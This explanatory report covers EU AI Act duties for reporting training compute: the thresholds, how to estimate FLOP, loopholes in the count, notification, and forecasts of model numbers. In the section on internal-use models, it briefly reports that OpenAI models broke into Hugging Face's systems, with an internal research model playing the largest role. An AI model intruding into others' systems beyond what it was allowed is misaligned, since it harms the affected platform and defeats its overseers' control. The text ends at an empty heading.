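# Reporting training compute to the EU AI Office under the AI Act

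## What EU law requires developers to report about training compute

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models on which other companies build such products. A company that puts one of these models on the European market must work out how much computation went into training it and, in most cases, keep the figure on file for regulators. If the figure is large enough, the company must also send it to the European Commission without waiting for a request.

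Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The similar abbreviation FLOPS refers to a chip's speed in operations per second. Training runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data.

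Two amounts of training compute matter in this section, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take a little over three years to reach 10^23 FLOP and about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips working together would reach 10^25 in under twelve days.

### Who has to report, and to whom

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products by other companies. The definition excludes a model that its developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

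The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, although a provider from outside the Union must first appoint a representative inside it. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The term covers uploading a model to a public repository and using it to run a chatbot. It also covers internal use if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

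These rules normally don't apply to a downstream modifier, which is a company that further trains somebody else's model. The Commission considers such a company a provider once its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The company then needs to document only its modification.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that member states' AI regulators can ask the Office to request information on their behalf.

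Developers have extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. It can spread through the many products that depend on the model. A model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Cumulative compute is a wider count that includes work such as generating private synthetic data and fine-tuning.

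Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives the reason for measuring computation. Systemic risk comes from particularly high capabilities, and people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities only after it is on the market. Computation was one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act came into force, so lawmakers set an initial threshold in FLOP and expected it to change as algorithms and hardware improved.

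### How the figure reaches regulators

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute exceeding 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects the notification to state the provider's estimate of that compute in FLOP.

The duty to keep technical documentation covers many more models. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from some that release open-source models, must document how it trained and tested the model and keep that record current. Annex XI requires the record to include at least the computational resources used for training (the Annex gives the number of floating-point operations as an example), the training time, and the energy consumption. The provider keeps the record and has to submit it only if the AI Office asks for it.

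If nobody requests the figure, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP may be on the European market for years without the AI Office learning how much compute was used to train it. The provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must report the figure without being asked, and the AI Office can still demand the full documentation.

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission groups this duty with the one on copyright, and the article does not require the summary to include a count of operations. Companies that build on the model receive separate documentation. The Commission's list of its contents includes intended tasks, architecture and the origin of the data, but not compute.

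### The 10^23 test

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The Act's articles do not state how much compute makes a model general-purpose. The Commission based this threshold on Recital 98, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from raw data without human labels.

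The 10^23 figure is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the working paper with the final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the figure because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which had built them only for research, and it decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Commission gives language special treatment because a model that produces it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and, in its view, no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

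The Commission considers a model trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP likely to be a general-purpose model, because it exceeds the compute threshold and generates text, and the breadth of its training data supports the same conclusion. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech also passes the test, since a transcript is text. But if transcription is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose model, and its provider has none of the duties described here. A chess program or weather model trained with the same compute fails the test because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text.

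Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if it turns out to be broadly competent. Orrick notes that under the working paper, compute and output type raised a rebuttable presumption, whereas the final text calls them "an indicative criterion". The Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks a model must be able to perform, so a provider with an unusual case has to judge for itself whether its model qualifies and be ready to defend that judgment.

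The table shows what usually follows from each level of compute.

| Training compute | Usual status | Duties concerning the compute figure | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model, unless it is unusually capable across many tasks | None under Chapter V | None under Chapter V |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model, if it generates language, or images or video from text, and is not confined to narrow tasks | Record the figure in the technical documentation; supply it if the AI Office asks (some open-source models are exempt) | Inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish the training-content summary |
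| Above 10^25 FLOP (cumulative) | General-purpose model with systemic risk, by presumption | Notify the Commission within two weeks; also record the figure and supply it on request, with no open-source exemption | All of the duties in the row above, plus evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft and attack |

A model in the middle row moves to the bottom one if the Commission designates it, whatever its compute.

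### Which texts bind

The two thresholds differ in legal force. The higher one is set in the Act, which binds providers directly. The Commission can change it only by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that either the European Parliament or the Council can block. The lower one, 10^23, appears only in the guidelines of July 2025, which the Commission can amend or withdraw on its own.

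Those guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. A provider may therefore reject the 10^23 test, but it would be relying on the Court to agree.

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Independent experts delivered it to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they meet their obligations, and the Commission then focuses on checking that they follow it. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information.

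Signing helps, but it does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies. Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

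### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later updates to an older model appear to share the 2027 deadline.

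In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission called technical dialogues with companies its first tool of choice and expected to continue them after August 2026. The AI Office sent its first official requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

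Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to providers with turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 300 million. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a ground for a fine, so a provider that carelessly gives the AI Office a wrong compute figure could be fined even if it has met every other duty.

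The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, but it did not change the rules on compute. It does not amend Articles 51 to 53, Article 55 or Annex XI, and it keeps the fines in Article 101 and the dates for model providers. The delays it introduced apply to high-risk AI systems, whose main rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers delayed those rules because, according to the preamble, the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies meant to oversee them were behind schedule.

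The amendment changed some related provisions. Article 56 used to let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the Union, which could have extended the Code beyond its signatories. The new wording drops that power, so the corresponding passage in the 2025 guidelines is out of date. The revised Article 97 keeps the Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold. That power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

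The Omnibus also lowered the maximum fine for breaking the rules on AI systems for companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Their maximum is now the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, makes no such exception, so the maximum fine for even a small provider is at least EUR 15 million.

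## How to estimate a model's training compute

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines explains what computation a provider should count and gives two formulas for adding it up. Providers may use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for instance when estimating before training has finished. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

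### What to count

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To check whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider must use the cumulative count, which covers all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first run that builds general abilities), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces).

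The Commission considers a complete list infeasible because training methods vary widely and change quickly, so it gives examples and warns that the exclusions may change. The examples mention distillation, which trains one model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of a "parent" model, and reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

| Computation | Part of the cumulative count? | The Commission's reason |
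|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider needed the discarded samples to select the good ones |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
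| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not be | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Need not be | They only diagnose the model and don't improve it |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | Need not be | They help only through lessons that people learn |
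| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not be | None |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Need not be | None |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Need not be | None |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. The same logic probably applies to reinforcement learning, which the annex does not mention by name. A model trained this way makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. These attempts are in effect private synthetic data, so the provider should presumably count the computation used to generate them, including any it discards.

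### Calculating from the model's architecture

A neural network trains through forward passes, which compute an output from an example, and backward passes, which work out how to adjust each parameter. A provider can multiply the number of full passes (one forward and one backward) by the number of operations in each. For some large language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the total number of parameters, and D is the total number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The factor is 6 because, for each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token.

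D includes repetitions. One of the Commission's reference models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The shortcut works for dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute about twentyfold. Its provider should count only the operations the model performs.

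The formula also omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the input, which grows with the length of the input. The Commission considers this work negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost any model with billions of parameters meets that condition, so the test excludes very few. The usual version of the test compares the input length with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), which is typically in the thousands. A provider that trains on very long inputs would therefore do better to count this work separately.

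### Calculating from the hardware

The other approach starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak performance of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation as a fraction. If the chips differ, H is an average weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

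Another of the Commission's reference models took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The Commission assumed a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. The formula uses the share of the chip's peak arithmetic performance that the training run achieved. Monitoring software often uses the same name for the share of time the chip was busy, which is usually much higher. A provider may also want to subtract recomputation, which it need not count. Software often deletes intermediate results from the forward pass to free memory, then calculates them again for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, so a count of everything the chips did could be a third too high.

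All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A provider that trains at 8 bits must use the 8-bit peak speed for H, and at the same utilisation it will reach 10^25 FLOP in about half the time. The Commission gives no reason for this rule, but it means providers don't have to agree on how to weight less precise operations.

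### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens and then fine-tunes it on another two trillion. It has also used a different 100-billion-parameter model to generate five trillion tokens of synthetic text, which it keeps private.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.4 × 10^13 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
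| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Cumulative training compute | | 1.06 × 10^25 |

The synthetic data puts the model just over the threshold. If that data had been public, the company could have left out the last stage, and the total would have been 9.6 × 10^24. Now suppose the company used only one trillion of the five trillion synthetic tokens, as part of the 14 trillion for pre-training. Counting only the tokens it kept would give 9.8 × 10^24, which is also below the threshold, but the guidelines require it to count all five trillion, including those it discarded.

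The company can check the result against its hardware records. If it used 8,000 H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, the GPUs together performed about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and all three stages would have taken about 39 days in total. If the logged training time is close to that, the two methods agree. But if utilisation was 35%, 39 days of training would amount to only 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

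Both figures are well within the permitted error. A margin of 30% around 1.06 × 10^25 runs from 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.38 × 10^25, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. The Commission compares the provider's estimate with the threshold and does not ask providers to add a safety margin. Two companies could therefore train identical models, estimate in good faith, and reach opposite conclusions about whether they have to notify the Commission. Larger models don't have this problem. With an estimate of 3 × 10^25, even the bottom of the range is more than twice the threshold.

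### Modifying someone else's model

To apply the Commission's one-third rule, a downstream modifier has to estimate both its own training compute and the original model's. For the model in the example, one third is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training it on nearly six trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on ten billion tokens would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

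The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number of operations would have caught modest changes to large models and missed big changes to small ones. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, but does not explain why it chose a third of the original model's training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that modest amounts of further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. If so, some of the most important changes will fall well below the threshold.

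The modifier often won't know the original model's training compute, since the documentation it receives need not include it. If the numbers of parameters (P) and training tokens (D) are public, the modifier can estimate the compute as 6 · P · D. If it can't, it uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other.

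The fallback is usually stricter than the rule it replaces. If a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP before it becomes a provider, while one that doesn't can use only 3.3 × 10^24, thirty times less. For an original model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and without systemic risk, the fallback limit is sixty times lower. The modifier can do little about this if the original provider doesn't disclose its training compute.

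A modifier can also cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold by building on a model that was below it. Suppose a modifier starts from an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own. It becomes a provider because it has added more than a third of the original model's training compute. The cumulative count includes the compute used to train any parameters it started from, so the modified model's total appears to be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

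Many companies fine-tune a model through an online service while the original provider keeps the parameters on its own servers, which can make it unclear who the modifier is. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the parameters an important factor.

### Loopholes in the count

Casper and colleagues propose counting all the computation a developer uses on a project, because a narrower rule gives developers a reason to move work into exempt categories. Their proposal is a useful test of the Commission's exclusions, although their paper does not address any particular law.

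Distillation is the largest gap. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. DeepSeek had not reported R1's development costs, so the example doesn't show how large the omission was.

Under the guidelines, the omitted compute could be very large. For example, a parent model with a trillion parameters might take 10^26 FLOP to train and another 10^24 FLOP to generate 500 billion private tokens. A new model with 20 billion parameters might then train on ten trillion tokens, including these, using another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's cumulative compute would be 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, even though training its parent took ten times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the new model as posing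 systemic risk, but the model's compute would not require its provider to notify anyone.

The Commission does not argue for the exclusion, but there are reasons for it. A single parent model may serve dozens of smaller models, and counting all of its training compute toward each would put even weak ones over the threshold. A company that pays for access to another company's model may also not know how much compute went into it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate in that case.

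The exclusion for public synthetic data is easier to exploit. The company in the worked example could publish its five trillion tokens, train on them, and bring its total down to 9.6 × 10^24. The Commission excludes such data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but a company can recognise data it generated itself. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free, open resources, but only those from others. They suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, for instance within the previous six months.

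Developers also train several versions of a model and keep the best. The paper would count the rejected versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI companies, had recommended leaving them out. The Commission's position is unclear. It counts rejected samples of synthetic data because the provider needed them to find the good ones, and the same could be true of rejected versions of a model. But it excludes experiments that are useful only for what the developers learn from them, and a provider could describe a rejected version that way.

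The Commission counts more safety work towards training compute than Casper and colleagues would. They would exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers are not penalised for doing them. The Commission excludes testing but counts refusal training, because it updates the model's parameters. Refusal training rarely uses enough compute to matter, except to a provider very close to the threshold.

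The paper also recommends an itemised report that justifies every exemption, which would at least let a regulator see how a provider had used these gaps. Under the annex, providers report their method, assumptions and uncertainties, but need not list what they left out. The paper's second proposal is a separate cost threshold. Human-written data is expensive but requires no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but requires a lot, so a developer that switched between them to stay under one threshold would move closer to the other.

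### No binding method yet

Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt a delegated act on how to measure and calculate the items in Annex XI, which include compute and energy consumption. Unlike the guidelines, such an act would bind providers. It would govern the figures in the technical documentation but would not necessarily settle how to count compute towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The Commission appears not to have adopted one. *Companion legislation*, an undated overview by the Austrian regulator RTR that was online in June 2026, lists this power among those the Commission had not yet used.

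The preparatory work has concentrated on energy. Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the AI Office, said that the Commission could put a methodology into a delegated act once it had one (Kroet, *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*, 2024). The Commission was still gathering evidence in spring 2026, when it consulted AI developers until 15 May for a study on the Act's energy objectives (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). It wants data on computational resources and hardware as well as electricity (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*), so the study could also lead to a common way of counting compute. On 8 October 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into AI models and energy consumption and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for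 energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

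## Notifying the Commission at 10^25 FLOP, and the dispute over that threshold

A company usually knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. EU lawmakers relied on this in Recital 112 of the AI Act when they required providers to notify the European Commission as soon as they know a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. A notification can therefore arrive months before the model exists.

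### When to notify and what to send

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks. If it is below, the provider should keep track of the compute it has used and expects to use throughout training and any further development of the model.

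Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and decides a year later to fine-tune it with another 2 × 10^24. The Commission regards both rounds as work on the same model. The two-week notification period starts when the company knows the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25, which is probably the day it approves the fine-tuning.

When a provider's plans are uncertain, it is harder to say when it "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. The Commission's test is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross it, but the Commission does not put a probability on "likely". *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed that providers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. It also called for more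 clarity about how certain a provider has to be, which the guidelines don't provide.

The provider must report its estimate in FLOP to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. The permitted margin of error is 30%, so the estimate may be less precise than two figures imply.

If a downstream company modifies a model with systemic risk so heavily that it becomes a provider itself, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and report the compute it used for the modification.

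### Contesting the classification

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The more promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, and the tools it is expected to use. The level of capability that the Commission treats as "most advanced" changes as the field develops. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model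 used 10^26.

A provider can instead concede that its model is highly capable and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this argument. In its view, a model that needs safeguards still poses a risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The Commission gives no example of an argument that would succeed.

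A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

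### Designation and failure to notify

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach among businesses and individual users.

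*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these criteria to ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 anyway, partly because of the unusual kind of input and output it handles. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its usual test for these is whether a model can generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins instead, so the Commission would first have to decide that it is general enough to be an exception.

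A designated provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

If a provider should have notified and didn't, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model acquired high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. With an ordinary designation, they start only when the Commission informs the provider. A company that fails to notify for a year could therefore have been breaking several other rules throughout that year.

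The Commission first has to discover the omission, and it has little independent evidence of how much compute companies use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use.

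### Models kept for internal use

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. Prompted by the incident, Andrš (2026) asked in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the Act covers models used only internally, and concluded that companies cannot assume it doesn't.

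The argument that the Act doesn't cover models used only internally starts from the Act's definitions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer that lets only its own staff use a model doesn't appear to supply it to anyone. The exclusion for research and prototyping also supports this argument. Recital 97 says the duties should not apply to purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

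The argument for covering unreleased models relies on that last condition. AI companies increasingly use their own models for AI research, and a company might use an unreleased model to write code or generate training data for its next commercial model. The main disagreement is over whether this makes the unreleased model "essential" to the product, and the guidelines do not settle it.

The Commission also has a broad idea of what counts as one model. An internal version of a model already on sale would seem to be covered, even if no customer ever uses it, because both versions come from the same pre-training run.

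The case that the Act covers an unreleased model is strong when the company runs a service on it or has already released a sibling from the same pre-training run. The case is much weaker for a separate model that the company uses only for research. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the use of AI models after training, treats the Act's exceptions for internal deployment as a real gap. The early notification rule doesn't clearly close that gap, because a developer with no plans to release a model can say it will not be a provider.

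### The case for and against a compute threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is currently the best way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risk, developers can measure it, and outsiders can check the figure. Regulators can also learn the size of a training run before there is a model to test. The paper recommends compute as a first filter and accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

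Some commenters on the Commission's draft guidelines took a similar view. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supported using compute "for now" because the amount of training data is a worse guide and providers already have to track compute for other purposes. It also proposed an optional test based on capabilities, but opposed relying on benchmarks alone because models soon reach the top scores and there is no standard way to run the benchmarks.

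One objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the threshold. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to build a leading model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and spending more computation when the model answers questions. The Commission's cumulative count makes the first three less effective, because a provider has to include the compute behind any parameters it inherits. It doesn't affect the fourth, because the threshold excludes computation used after training.

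CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, objects more broadly to a threshold based on a single quantity. It considers this a significant departure from lawmakers' original approach of building the Act around the uses of AI systems, whatever the technology (CERRE, 2025).

A measure of capability would avoid some of these problems. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of many benchmarks into a common scale of general capability. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying ones. A regulator could then see which models are near the top of the scale. But the scale needs test results, or forecasts of them, so it would not easily replace a figure that a company can calculate before training.

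If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year, a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall, but one meant to catch only leading models should rise if leading companies use more compute each year. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, has reason to oppose that, because a model that can provide such help does not become safer when a larger one appears.

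### How many models pass the threshold

The largest training runs now use far more compute than the threshold. In 2023 the largest known run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. Developers of newer models may have used more compute without publishing a figure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

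Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It could not rule out another 22, though it believed they were below the threshold. The list ends around the middle of 2025, so the number must be higher now. Like the Commission, Epoch AI does not count each fine-tuned version as a separate model.

These are estimates, and Epoch AI labels ten of the 33 as speculative. When a developer hasn't disclosed enough to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and six of the 33 have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

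Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of models above training-compute thresholds would grow. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their forecasts for two fixed thresholds and for one that moves with the largest training run.

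| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | No figure given | 14–16 a year, 2025–2028 | 6–35 a year |

The last row counts models released in a single year, while the other rows are running totals, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Fifteen models a year would add up to 60 over four years. The important difference is that the yearly number stays about the same under the moving threshold but grows each year under a fixed one.

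The number of models that the EU will supervise may differ from the forecast. Kumar and Manning note that some forecast models will never reach the European market and that others came out before the rules applied, which would lower the total. Heavily modified models could raise it, and Kumar and Manning's data miss many less prominent models.

Even the low end of the range would be a lot of work for a small staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026. If there were 165 models, the unit would have between four and five per person.

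Raising the threshold once would not help for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by spring 2025, so a tenfold increase would gain the Commission less than two years. The projection for 2027 ranges from 10 to 80 models, depending on investment and on how many companies can afford the largest runs, but the number grows quickly in every scenario. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

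A threshold tied to the largest run would do this automatically, but it would be less predictable. A provider would need to know how much compute its biggest competitor had used, which companies often keep secret, and another company's training run could change its duties. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing a new figure at fixed intervals. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts.

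### Who wants to change it, and what the Commission has done

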